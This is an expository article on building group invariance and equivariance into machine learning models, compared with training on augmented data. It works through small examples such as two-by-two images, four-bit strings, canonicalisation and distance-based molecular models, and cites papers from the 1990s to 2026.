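# Building Invariance into a Model Instead of Training on Augmented Data

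## What is an invariance, and what does data augmentation do?

A prediction task has an invariance when a certain kind of change to the input does not change the correct answer. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone shifts it ten pixels to the left. A molecule has the same energy whichever way it faces, and a shopping bill has the same total whatever order the items are in. The person training the model knows this before collecting any data and can use it in two ways. One is data augmentation, which means training the model on transformed copies of the examples as well as the originals. The other is to design the model so that its output cannot change under the transformation, whatever values training gives to its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Researchers have compared these options since at least the early 1990s, and today they mostly do so using group theory,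 the branch of algebra that deals with symmetry.

### Four turns of a small image

Suppose an image has two by two pixels, with the top-left pixel black and the other three white. A quarter-turn clockwise moves the black pixel to the top right. A second moves it to the bottom right, a third to the bottom left, and a fourth restores the original image.

A *transformation* is a rule that turns any input into another input of the same kind, such as "rotate by 90 degrees". The rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a *group*, which means that applying any two in a row gives a rotation in the set (90 and then 180 degrees is 270), each has a reverse in the set (270 undoes 90), and the set includes doing nothing (rotating by 0). The rotations by 0 and 90 degrees alone are not a group, since rotating by 90 degrees twice gives a rotation by 180, which is missing. Cropping can't belong to a group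 because nothing restores the pixels it removes. The usual notation is $G$ for the group, $|G|$ for the number of its members when finite (here four), and $gx$ for the result of applying the member $g$ to the input $x$.

The *orbit* of an input is the set of all inputs that the group can turn it into. For the small image, the orbit consists of the four images with exactly one black pixel. A *representative* is any one member chosen to stand for the whole orbit, such as the image with the black pixel at the top left.

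There are sixteen black-and-white images of this size, and they fall into six orbits:

| Orbit | Images in it | A representative (top row / bottom row) |
|---|---|---|
| All white | 1 | □□ / □□ |
| One black pixel | 4 | ■□ / □□ |
| Two black pixels side by side | 4 | ■■ / □□ |
| Two black pixels on a diagonal | 2 | ■□ / □■ |
| Three black pixels | 4 | ■■ / ■□ |
| All black | 1 | ■■ / ■■ |

In the *quotient space*, each orbit is a single point, so here the space has six points instead of the original sixteen. This is more than $16/|G| = 4$ because some images look the same after a turn and so have smaller orbits. At realistic image sizes, such images are very rare, and the quotient space is smaller than the original by a factor very close to $|G|$.

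A function $f$ is *invariant* if $f(gx) = f(x)$ for every input $x$ and every member $g$ of the group, which means it has one value per orbit. The number of black pixels in the small image is invariant, but the colour of the top-left pixel is not, because that pixel is black in the representative and white in the other three members of the orbit. Six values are enough to specify an invariant function on all sixteen images. The argument that an invariant model needs only one example from each orbit is based on this fact.

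In many tasks, the output should transform along with the input. If a molecule is rotated, for example, the forces on its atoms rotate too. A function is *equivariant* if $f(gx) = g f(x)$, meaning that transforming the input before applying $f$ gives the same result as transforming the output afterwards. Swapping black and white in the small image is equivariant to rotation, because the final picture is the same whether we turn the image before or after the swap. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, use a slightly more general definition, in which the output may transform differently from the input. Invariance is the special case in which the output doesn't change. They also explain why the inner layers of a network usually need equivariance, even when the final answer should be invariant. If the early layers kept only the fact that an eye, a nose and a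 mouth occur somewhere in the picture, the later layers could not check whether the three are arranged as a face.

### Training as minimising an average

Training starts from $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and a model $f_\theta$ whose behaviour depends on its parameters $\theta$. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far a prediction lies from the label, for example as the squared difference between them. Training then looks for the parameters that make the average loss small:

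$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This formula includes only the training inputs. For example, say a very small model has four weights $a, b, c, d$, one for each pixel, going clockwise from the top left, and its output is the sum of the weights on the black pixels. If we train it on one example, the image with the black pixel at the top left and the label 1, the loss is $(a-1)^2$. Training sets $a$ to 1 and leaves the other three weights where they started. If they started at zero, the model gets the training image right but its three turned copies wrong.

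Augmentation brings those copies into the average. The simplest version draws $k$ transformations $g_1, \dots, g_k$ at random and applies each of them to every example, keeping the label:

$$R_k(\theta) = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ell\big(f_\theta(g_j x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

*The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) analyses this form. (If the task is equivariant, the label must be transformed along with the input.) Deep learning more often uses a different routine, which *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) sets out step by step. At each step, the training program picks a small random batch of examples, applies a new random transformation to each, and computes the gradient of the loss on the transformed batch, meaning the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the parameters slightly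 in the opposite direction. The program never has to store the enlarged data set on disk.

Chen and colleagues point out that these random steps follow, on average, the gradient of a definite quantity, which is the loss averaged over the whole group:

$$\bar{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \ell\big(f_\theta(g x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

For the four-weight model this comes to $\tfrac14\big[(a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2 + (c-1)^2 + (d-1)^2\big]$. It is zero only when all four weights equal 1, where the model counts black pixels and is therefore invariant. If the draw had produced only the rotations by 0 and 90 degrees, $c$ and $d$ could still take any value. A linear model with four weights is an easy case, and large networks do not always become exactly invariant.

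The inner average is the same whichever member of the orbit is in the training set, because the sum runs over all of them. This averages the losses, which is different from averaging the model's *outputs* over the orbit. Suppose the weights are $a = 1$ and $b = c = d = 0$. The outputs on the four copies are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average loss is three quarters. Averaging the outputs first gives a prediction of one quarter for every copy, with a loss of nine sixteenths. This prediction is invariant, although it is wrong. Averaging outputs, or *orbit averaging*, is one way to build an invariance into a model, whereas augmentation changes only the loss, not the architecture.

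### Why a continuous group can only be sampled

With quarter-turns, the sum over $G$ has four terms and a program can compute all of them. Now let the image turn by any angle. Steps of one degree give 360 copies and steps of a tenth of a degree give 3,600, and between any two angles there is always another. The orbit has infinitely many members, no data set can hold them all, and the sum becomes an integral over the angle $\alpha$, with $r_\alpha$ standing for rotation by that angle:

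$$\bar{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{0}^{2\pi} \ell\big(f_\theta(r_\alpha x_i),\, y_i\big)\, d\alpha$$

The factor $1/2\pi$ makes every angle equally likely. Such an even spread over a group is called the Haar measure, and its defining property is that following every transformation with one more fixed transformation leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The spread doesn't have to be even. In the mid-1990s, Leen's *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning* used an integral of this kind with an adjustable density over the transformations, so that small distortions could be more likely than large ones. Practitioners often want this because a large shift can push the object out of the picture, as Bouyahia and colleagues note.

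For a neural network the integral has no convenient formula, so training uses random samples instead. A run that goes through the data a hundred times, with a new angle each time, covers at most a hundred orientations of each image. At other angles, the output depends on how the trained function interpolates. Finite groups can also be too large to cover. Twenty items have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orders, so a model that should ignore the order of a twenty-item list cannot be trained on every ordering of even one example.

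Bouyahia and colleagues split the gap between a model's error on new data and its augmented training loss into three parts. The first comes from how augmentation changes the data distribution, and the second from the limited number of original examples. The third is this shortfall, which comes from averaging over a finite sample of transformations instead of the whole group. In their bound, the third part disappears when training uses the whole group, which is possible for four quarter-turns but not for rotations by any angle.

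### Symmetry of the task and symmetry of the data

"The problem is symmetric under rotation" can mean two things. It can mean that rotating an image never changes its correct label, which is a symmetry of the task, or that all orientations of an image are equally common, which is a symmetry of the data. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) observe in *To Augment or Not to Augment?* that people who use augmentation or equivariant networks state the first assumption but often make the second without stating it.

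The task can be symmetric without the data being symmetric, and the reverse is also possible. If the label of the small image is whether exactly one pixel is black, turning the image never changes the label, so the task is symmetric. The data are not symmetric, though, if they come from a scanner that nearly always leaves the black pixel at the top left. If the label is instead whether the black pixel is in the top row, and all four orientations are equally common, the data are symmetric but the task is not. Augmentation that kept the original label would then mislabel two of every four copies.

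In photographs, baseballs appear in any orientation, while coffee mugs mostly stand upright with the handle at the side. Lawrence and colleagues, who make this comparison, call the uneven frequencies a *symmetry bias*. A mug lying on its side is still a mug, so the task is still symmetric, but the bias can affect whether augmentation or a built-in invariance helps at all. Bouyahia and colleagues describe sampling without this bias as first picking an orbit and then picking a member of it, typically with equal chances for all members. With symmetry bias, some members of an orbit are more likely to be picked than others.

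It can be hard to tell a failure of task symmetry from symmetry bias. Bouyahia and colleagues cite the handwritten digits 6 and 9 as an example of rotation changing a label, which would make this a failure of task symmetry. Lawrence and colleagues treat the same pair as symmetry bias. In their view, an upside-down 6 is still a 6 that happens to look like a 9, and readers can tell the two apart because people write digits the right way up. Under either interpretation, the advice is not to rotate digits by 180 degrees when augmenting data.

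### A short history

The best-known built-in invariance is that of convolutional networks to shifts, an idea that Chen and colleagues trace back at least to Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, by Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, describes how a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories used the idea at the end of that decade to read zip codes on American mail. Their network slides a small detector, five pixels by five, across the image and uses the same weights at every position. In the first layer, 576 units share a single set of 26 weights, and the whole network has 98,442 connections but only 2,578 free parameters. Shifting the digit shifts the resulting map of detections without otherwise changing it, so the layer is equivariant to shifts. It is not equivariant to rotations, because an upright detector responds differently to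 a turned image. Cohen and Welling addressed this in 2016 with layers that apply each detector at every position in four orientations, and optionally in mirror image. Their networks set a record at the time on a collection of rotated handwritten digits, with an error of 2.28 percent, and started the current work on group-equivariant networks.

Meanwhile, researchers in the 1990s were studying how to teach invariances by example. Poggio and Vetter (1992), in *Recognition and Structure from One 2D Model View*, proved that a single view, barring accidental ones, is enough to recognise a three-dimensional object with mirror symmetry. Further "virtual" views then follow from the first by symmetry. Abu-Mostafa (1992), in *A Method for Learning from Hints*, defined a hint as any known property of the unknown function. An invariance hint consists of pairs of inputs that should receive the same output,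 and training penalises the squared difference between the two outputs, which requires no labels. He recommended hints for cases where the invariance could not be built in, and held that direct implementation, where feasible, realises "the full benefit of the hint". Burges and Scholkopf, in *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*, noted that virtual examples slow training but work with any learning method and any invariance, a trade-off that still applies. By shifting selected training digits one pixel in each of four directions and retraining, they cut the error on 10,000 test digits from 1.4 to 1.0 percent. Girosi and Chan (1995), in *Prior knowledge and the creation of “virtual” examples for RBF networks*, showed that imposing a symmetry as a constraint and adding virtual examples lead to exactly the same solution for functions with radial symmetry, whose value depends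 only on the distance from a centre.

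## Why would an invariant model need only one example out of many equivalent ones?

An invariant model gives the same output for every member of an orbit. If the correct label is also the same for every member, the model makes the same error on all of them, so transformed copies of a training example add nothing to training. This result is exact and has a short proof, but it depends on some conditions that are easy to overlook.

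### Why the copies change nothing in training

Take an example $x$ with label $y$, a transformation $g$ that leaves the correct label unchanged, and a model that is invariant for every setting $\theta$ of its parameters. The model gives $x$ and its copy $gx$ the same output, so the two have the same loss:

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(gx),\, y\big) = \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big)$$

Because this holds for every $\theta$, the two sides are the same function of $\theta$ and have the same gradient. In the augmented loss, the inner sum therefore consists of $|G|$ equal terms, and dividing by $|G|$ leaves just one of them:

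$$\bar{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \ell\big(f_\theta(g x_i),\, y_i\big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) = R(\theta)$$

The same cancellation works for any $k$ randomly drawn transformations and for the integral over a continuous group. No data set can hold an image at every angle, but a rotation-invariant model does not need the missing angles, because each would contribute the same number.

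With orbit averaging, the output of the four-weight model becomes $s$ times the number of black pixels, where $s = (a+b+c+d)/4$. If we train this model on the image with one black pixel at the top left and the label 1, the loss is $(s-1)^2$, and the three rotated copies have the same loss. Training brings $s$ to 1, so the model gets all four images right after seeing one, whereas without averaging it got only the training image right.

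The proof requires the model to be invariant at every setting of its parameters. Suppose all four weights of the original model, without averaging, happen to equal 0.5. The output is then half the number of black pixels, which is invariant, and the loss is 0.25 on each of the four copies. The gradients still differ, because training on the first image changes only $a$ and training on its quarter-turned copy changes only $b$. One training step on the first image alone would therefore break the invariance, which can't happen when the invariance is built into the architecture.

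Two training runs that start from the same parameters and use the same examples in the same order will therefore take the same steps, apart from rounding, even if one run transforms the examples first. Processing ten copies of each example takes ten times the computation and gives the same result. Beck and Ochs (2025), in *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning*, call augmentation "theoretically redundant" for such models. The invariant model can itself need extra computation, though. The averaged four-weight model, for example, processes four turned copies of every image internally. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested small networks that average over rotations in this way and reports that they need less data but roughly the same total training computation.

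### One value for each orbit

Since an invariant function has one value per orbit, it defines a function on the quotient space. If $[x]$ stands for the orbit of $x$, this function is

$$\tilde{f}([x]) = f(x)$$

This definition would fail for a function that is not invariant, because the right-hand side would depend on which member of the orbit we picked. Conversely, any function on the orbits gives an invariant function on the inputs. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) use this correspondence in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* to treat learning an invariant function as learning an ordinary function on a smaller space.

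If the label is constant on each orbit, the loss is too. For a finite set of inputs, where $x$ has probability $p(x)$ and correct label $y(x)$, we can then group the expected loss by orbit:

$$\sum_{x} p(x)\, \ell\big(f(x), y(x)\big) = \sum_{O} p(O)\, \ell\big(f(x_O), y(x_O)\big)$$

Here $O$ runs over the orbits, $x_O$ is the representative of $O$, and $p(O)$ is the total probability of its members. An invariant model that does well on the representatives does equally well on the other members of their orbits. Mroueh, Voinea and Poggio (2015) derived the continuous version of this equation in *Learning with Group Invariant Features*. They called the set of representatives the "core set" and concluded that minimising the training loss on it is enough.

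Their derivation assumes that the data are symmetric, with all members of an orbit equally likely. The finite formula doesn't need this assumption, because the probabilities within an orbit add up however uneven they are. Beck and Ochs proved the corresponding result without it, and their theorem also covers shifts of any distance, for which no uniform probability distribution exists. So if a scanner nearly always leaves the black pixel at the top left, an invariant model trained on its images will do just as well on the turned versions.

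### Four-bit strings

If we read the pixels of the small image clockwise from the top left, writing 1 for black and 0 for white, we get a string of four bits. A quarter-turn is then a cyclic shift that moves the last bit to the front. The six orbits of the 16 images can be represented by 0000, 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1111.

Suppose the task is to learn a yes-or-no function of the string. If each string can have either answer, there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible functions. An invariant function has one answer per orbit, which leaves $2^6 = 64$. Each correct label halves the number of remaining candidates, unless the earlier labels already determine it:

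| Strings with known labels | Possible functions, no constraint | Possible invariant functions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65,536 | 64 |
| 0001 | 32,768 | 32 |
| 0001, 0010 | 16,384 | 32 |
| 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000 | 4,096 | 32 |
| One string from each orbit | 1,024 | 1 |

The three shifted copies of 0001 are informative for a learner without the constraint and useless for one with it.

The saving is a factor of $16/6$, or about 2.7, instead of the group size of 4, because the orbits of 0000, 1111 and 0101 have fewer than 4 members. By Burnside's lemma, the number of orbits equals the number of inputs each member of the group leaves unchanged, averaged over the group. Doing nothing leaves all 16 strings unchanged, a shift by one place leaves 2, by two places 4, and by three places 2, so there are $(16+2+4+2)/4 = 6$ orbits. With longer strings, the saving comes close to the group size. The 1,048,576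 strings of 20 bits fall into 52,488 orbits, a saving of 19.98 for a group of 20 shifts.

These ratios compare how many separate values a learner has to determine. The number of examples it needs to reach a given error also depends on label noise and on how smoothly the answer varies from one orbit to another.

### Conditions and limits

All inputs in an orbit must have the same label. If the task is to report the first bit of a string, 1000 and 0001 have different answers, but an invariant model gives them the same one, so it will get one of them wrong however much data it has. The condition only matters for inputs that can occur. *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (2022) states it for the orbits of natural data. Beck and Ochs require it only for inputs that occur, and give a full cup of water turned upside down as an example of one that doesn't.

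One example gives an invariant model the label of every input in the same orbit, but not the labels of other orbits. In the table, knowing the label of 0001 gives no information about 0011. Random sampling also repeats some orbits before it reaches others. If all 16 strings are equally likely, it takes about 26 draws on average to see every orbit, mainly because 0000 and 1111 each have only a 1 in 16 chance of appearing on each draw. Seeing all 16 strings takes about 54 draws. Realistic problems have far too many orbits to sample them all, and most test inputs belong to orbits that are absent from the training set. The model has to infer their labels from other orbits, for example by assuming that similar molecules have similar energies.

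To learn from one example per orbit, an invariant model must also be able to tell different orbits apart. A function that gives every input the same answer is invariant but useless. Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015), in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, therefore also require selectivity, meaning that two inputs have the same representation only if one is a transformed version of the other. The number of ones in a four-bit string is invariant but not selective, since 0011 and 0101 both have two. A model given only this number can express 32 of the 64 invariant functions. If it is also given the number of neighbouring pairs of ones, counting the last and first bits as neighbours, it can distinguish all six orbits and express all 64.

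A second example from the same orbit can still help when labels are noisy. Suppose a molecule's true energy is 10 units and a laboratory measures 10.6. A second, independent measurement, with the molecule recorded in another orientation, gives 9.8. An invariant model must give both orientations the same energy, and the value with the smallest squared loss is the mean, 10.2, which is closer to the truth than the first measurement. With $m$ independent measurements, the variance of the mean is $m$ times smaller than that of a single one. Augmented copies don't have this effect because they repeat the first label, including its error, so the mean of ten copies is still 10.6.

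The noise must not depend on orientation. Beck and Ochs assume that the noise is independent of the input, and Mroueh and colleagues assume that each label has the same probability for every member of an orbit. An annotator who mislabels upside-down photographs more often than upright ones would break both assumptions.

If the task is equivariant, the label of the copy $gx$ is $gy$, and the proof needs an extra step:

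$$\ell\big(f(gx),\, gy\big) = \ell\big(g f(x),\, gy\big) = \ell\big(f(x),\, y\big)$$

The first equality holds because the model is equivariant. The second holds only if transforming the prediction and the label together leaves the loss unchanged. The squared distance between a predicted force and the true one meets this condition, since rotating two arrows together doesn't change the distance between their tips. The sum of the absolute errors along each axis doesn't meet it, because the sum depends on the direction of the error. If the error is one unit along the horizontal axis, the loss is 1, but after a 45-degree rotation the error has a component of about 0.71 along each axis and the loss is 1.41. With that loss, augmentation can change the training of even an exactly equivariant model. Beck and Ochs, who state the condition, list absolute error among the losses that satisfy it for rotations,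 which is true for the single-number outputs in their theorems but not for vectors such as forces. If the label doesn't change, as in classification, every loss satisfies the condition.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument has more than one originator. Abu-Mostafa credited Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* with the idea of building an invariance directly into a model's structure. The book's group invariance theorem shows, roughly, that a perceptron (an early one-layer network) can compute an invariant function with equal weights on features that the group turns into one another. According to *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (2023), a response to the book's theorems led to a research programme by John Shawe-Taylor and Jeffrey Wood on building more general symmetries into neural networks.

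Abu-Mostafa's work on hints began around 1989, according to his *Machines That Learn from Hints* (1995). His doctoral student Fyfe came close to the modern formulation in *Invariance hints and the VC dimension* (1992), which defined an invariance as a division of the input space into parts on which the function is constant. These parts play the role of orbits, although they need not come from a group. Fyfe noted that if an explicit transformation defines the invariance, one can build a network that necessarily satisfies it. Otherwise, invariance hints are meant to replace some of the labelled examples.

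Abu-Mostafa (1993), in *Hints and the VC Dimension*, analysed how much such a hint helps. The VC dimension of a class of functions is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of yes-or-no answers. It is used in learning theory to estimate how many examples a learner needs. For functions of four-bit strings, imposing invariance lowers the VC dimension from 16 to 6, the number of orbits. Abu-Mostafa also defined a VC dimension for the hint itself, to estimate how many examples a model needs to "absorb" the hint, but a model with the invariance built in doesn't need these examples.

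Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT made the idea of learning from a single example prominent. In *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity* (2013), Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues conjectured that invariance to transformations is the key to recognising objects from very few labelled examples, as people do. They proved the conjecture for shifts and closely related transformations, and illustrated it with computer-generated images of cars and airplanes. When all the images had the same viewpoint, lighting, position and scale, a simple classifier that compared raw pixels performed well after training on one image of each class.

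Learning a class from one example is a stronger result than learning an orbit from one example. The orbit argument applies directly to identifying a particular car, because the classifier only has to recognise transformed versions of one object. Different cars are not transformed versions of one another, so one example is enough for the whole class only if aligned cars look more like each other than like airplanes. The experiment supports the conjecture for these two classes, but the classifier's success depends on this resemblance as well as on the invariance.

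Later work turned the informal argument into general theorems. Elesedy (2022), in *Group Symmetry in PAC Learning*, proved that learning with invariant or equivariant models reduces to learning on orbit representatives for any compact group. Compact groups include all finite groups and the rotations, but not shifts of unlimited distance. PAC, short for "probably approximately correct", is a standard framework for studying how many examples a learner needs to come close to the best available error with high probability. Elesedy (2023), in *Symmetry and Generalisation in Machine Learning*, describes the reduction as a "common intuition" that needed a formal statement. Beck and Ochs extended the result to groups that are not compact. For simplicity, they assume that every transformation except doing nothing changes every input, which excludes strings such as 0000 and 0101. The equality of the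 plain and augmented losses does not depend on that assumption.

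## How is an invariance built into a model?

The argument for one example per orbit requires a model that is invariant at every setting of its parameters. One way to get such a model is to keep an ordinary network and process its inputs or outputs, for example by rotating every input to a standard orientation or by averaging the outputs over transformed copies of the input. The alternative is to restrict the network's layers, or the quantities it takes as input, so that no parameter setting can break the symmetry.

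### Averaging over the orbit

Orbit averaging, which takes the mean of a model's outputs over all transformed copies of the input, works with any network $f$:

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} f(gx)$$

If we replace $x$ by a transformed copy $hx$, the terms become $f(ghx)$. As $g$ runs through the group, $gh$ does too, so these are the same terms in a different order and their average stays the same. The invariance is exact for every $f$.

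Averaging reduced the four-weight model to counting black pixels, but a nonlinear $f$ can keep more information. Let $f$ be the product of the two pixels in the top row, with black as 1 and white as 0. Its average over the four turns is a quarter of the number of neighbouring black pairs. This average is 1/4 for two black pixels side by side and 0 for two on a diagonal, although both images have the same number of black pixels.

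If the output should transform with the input, the program must undo each transformation on the corresponding output before averaging, so the terms become $g^{-1}f(gx)$. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023), this average is the equivariant function closest to $f$ in the least-squares sense.

The average must include the whole group. If we use only the turns by 0 and 90 degrees in the example, an image with a black top row gets 1/2 and an image with a black bottom row gets 0, although they belong to the same orbit. When a group is too large to average over, programs often use a random sample of its transformations, which makes the invariance only approximate.

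### Sharing weights

A convolutional layer, like those in the zip-code network, is equivariant to shifts because it uses the same small filter at every position. Each output is a weighted sum of the pixels under the filter. Taking the largest output over all positions, called pooling, makes the result invariant. The invariance is exact except at the edges of the image, where pixels can move out of view. Many networks also keep only every second position to save computation, and Cohen and Welling note that this limits the equivariance to shifts by an even number of pixels.

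Sharing weights also works for lists whose order doesn't matter. The DeepSets construction, which Sverdlov (2026) describes in *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, applies one function $\phi$ to every item, adds the results and passes the total to a second function $\rho$:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \rho\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(x_i)\Big)$$

Summing $\phi(x)$ over the items gives the same total in any order. The choice of $\phi$ determines what information about the items the total keeps. With $\phi(x) = x$, the sets {1, 4} and {2, 3} both give 5, but with $\phi(x) = (x, x^2)$ they give (5, 17) and (5, 13).

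A group convolution for quarter-turns also applies each filter in four orientations. If $x(p)$ is the value of the image at pixel $p$, and $\psi$ is the filter, the output for a combined shift and turn $g$ is

$$[x \star \psi](g) = \sum_{p} x(p)\, \psi(g^{-1}p)$$

On the two-by-two image, a filter of the same size fits in only one position, which leaves just the four orientations. Let its weights be 1, 2, 0 and 0, going clockwise from the top left:

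| Filter turned by | Weights, clockwise from top left | Output for a black top row | Output for a black right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 2, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 90° | 0, 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 180° | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 270° | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 |

The second image is the first after a quarter-turn clockwise. Its outputs are the same four numbers, each moved down one row, with the last moved to the top, so the layer is equivariant. The largest output is 3 for both images. Two black pixels on a diagonal give 1, 2, 1 and 2, with a maximum of 2, so the maximum also distinguishes the two arrangements. The sum of the four outputs would be invariant too, but it is 6 for any two black pixels, so it would not distinguish the arrangements.

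A second layer can combine the outputs for different orientations, as long as it uses the same pattern for all four. For example, adding each output to the one below it, and the last to the first, gives 4, 1, 2, 5 for the first image and 5, 4, 1, 2 for the second. The numbers have again moved down by one. Any number of such layers can come before the pooling step. On a larger image, each turned filter produces a map of outputs. A quarter-turn of the image then turns every map and moves it to the next orientation.

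The equivariance to quarter-turns is exact because a quarter-turn moves every pixel onto another pixel, which a 45-degree turn doesn't do. Cohen and Welling point out that convolution over continuous groups is well defined mathematically but may be hard to approximate in an equivariant way.

### Using only invariant inputs

Another option is to give the network only quantities that the transformation leaves unchanged. The distances between the atoms of a molecule stay the same when it moves or turns, so any function of those distances is exactly invariant. The difficulty is choosing quantities that keep the information needed for the task.

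By a classical theorem, every function of several vectors that is invariant to rotations and reflections about a fixed origin can be written using only the vectors' inner products. The inner product $v_i \cdot v_j$ of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates, and it depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. *Scalars are universal* (Villar, Hogg and colleagues, 2021) proposes networks based on this theorem and gives a short proof. The vectors can be reconstructed from their inner products up to a rotation or reflection, and an invariant function has the same value for every reconstruction, so the inner products determine its value.

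For example, let $v_1 = (3, 4)$ and $v_2 = (1, 0)$. Then $v_1 \cdot v_1 = 25$, $v_1 \cdot v_2 = 3$ and $v_2 \cdot v_2 = 1$. Starting from these three numbers, we can place $v_1$ along the horizontal axis, at $(5, 0)$. The horizontal coordinate of $v_2$ must then be 0.6 to give an inner product of 3. Since $v_2$ has length 1, its vertical coordinate is either 0.8 or −0.8.

These two solutions are mirror images with the same inner products, so we can't use the inner products to determine which is a rotated version of the original pair. If reflections can change the answer, the network also needs determinants. Here the determinant of the original pair is $3 \times 0 - 4 \times 1 = -4$, so the correct solution is the one with −0.8, because $5 \times (-0.8) = -4$.

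As Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Is Distance Matrix Enough for Geometric Deep Learning?*, the distances between all pairs of points in a set determine its shape, but they too are the same for its mirror image. A model that uses only distances must therefore make the same prediction for the left-handed and right-handed forms of a molecule, even for properties that differ between them, such as their effect as a drug.

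Many networks lose more than this because of how they process the distances. In a message-passing network, each atom repeatedly updates its features by combining information from its neighbours, without regard to their order. Suppose six identical atoms form either a regular hexagon or two separate equilateral triangles, all with sides of length 1. Either way, every atom has two neighbours at distance 1. *On the Expressive Power of Geometric Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, Bodnar and colleagues, 2023) gives this pair as an example of structures that networks using only neighbour distances can't distinguish. Angles would distinguish them, since the hexagon has angles of 120 degrees and the triangles have angles of 60.

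Giving every atom its distances to all the others helps, but it is not always enough. Li and colleagues constructed two different sets of points, taken from the corners of regular icosahedra, in which every point has the same unordered list of distances. A network that keeps features only for single points may fail to tell these sets apart, even though the distances contain the necessary information. Li and colleagues also proved that networks that keep features for pairs of points can approximate any function of the shape that is invariant to rotations, translations and reflections.

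### Moving every input to a standard pose

Canonicalisation replaces each input $x$ with the representative of its orbit, $c(x)$, and then runs an ordinary network $f$ on it, so the model is $f(c(x))$. The program could turn the small image until its four-bit string, read as a binary number, is as large as possible, so that 0010 becomes 1000. The invariance is exact if $c$ gives the same result for every member of an orbit. For equivariant outputs, the program also has to apply the reverse turn to the prediction.

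*On the Role of Rotation Equivariance in Monocular 2D-to-3D Human Pose Lifting* (2026) applies this to estimating three-dimensional body positions from flat images. The program rotates each two-dimensional skeleton so that the line from the pelvis to the neck is vertical, makes a prediction, and rotates the result back. If the pelvis and neck coincide in the image, as they do in 34 training poses and 12 test poses of the Human3.6M data set, that line has no direction, so the program uses the line from the middle of the hips to the middle of the shoulders instead.

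A network can also learn to choose the pose. One version of the robotics system *Eq.Bot* (2025) uses an equivariant network with one output for each quarter-turn, and the largest output determines the standard orientation. Turning the image moves the largest output to the corresponding orientation, so the choice is consistent. If the network that chooses the pose is not equivariant, different members of an orbit can end up in different poses. The network's errors then pass directly into the prediction, as *SAVLA* (2026) notes.

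Symmetric inputs need separate treatment. The image with two black pixels on a diagonal looks the same after a half-turn, so two different turns bring it to its standard pose. Either turn works if the output only needs to be invariant. But no equivariant rule can choose the turn, because a half-turn of the image would have to change the choice by a half-turn, even though the image stays the same. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) describes a relaxed definition that requires ordinary equivariance only for inputs without such symmetries.

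### Why the standard pose can jump

A rule might rotate two numbered points in the plane about the origin until the first lies on the positive horizontal axis. If the first point is at (0.01, 0) and the second at (1, 0), the rule leaves both in place. If the first point is instead at (−0.01, 0), the rule rotates both by 180 degrees, and the second ends up at (−1, 0). A change of 0.02 in the original points has moved the second point by 2 in the network's input, so the prediction may change completely.

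Some groups have rules without such jumps. Moving the centre of a set of points to the origin is continuous, and so is sorting a list of numbers. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, proved that no continuous rule exists for rotations of two or more points in the plane, or three or more in space. The same is true for reordering two or more points in the plane or in space.

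The case of reordering two points has a simple proof. Suppose a continuous rule determines which of any two separate points in the plane comes first. Let two points, A and B, move around each other through a half-turn, so that they swap positions without meeting. The rule can't switch their order without a jump, so if A came first at the start, it must still come first at the end. But the two occupied positions are the same as before, so the rule must still put the point in A's old position first. That point is now B, which is a contradiction.

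Dym and colleagues also showed that canonicalisation turns every continuous network into a continuous model only if the canonicalisation rule is continuous. If the rule has a jump, a predicted energy can change abruptly when an atom moves very slightly.

The model is still exactly invariant, so one example still gives it the answer for a whole orbit, but it is worse at inferring the answers for similar orbits. Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026) analysed this in *When and How to Canonize* by counting the small balls needed to cover the inputs that reach the network. Fewer balls give a smaller upper bound on the gap between training error and error on new data. The number for canonicalised inputs lies between those for the quotient space and the original space.

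When sign doesn't matter, taking the absolute value of a number reaches the lower limit. A different rule, which gives $|t|$ when $|t|$ is above 1/2 and $-|t|$ otherwise, sends 0.51 to 0.51 and 0.49 to −0.49. These outputs are far apart although the inputs' orbits are close. For data near 1/2 and −1/2, this rule doesn't improve the bound. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the actual errors follow the same order.

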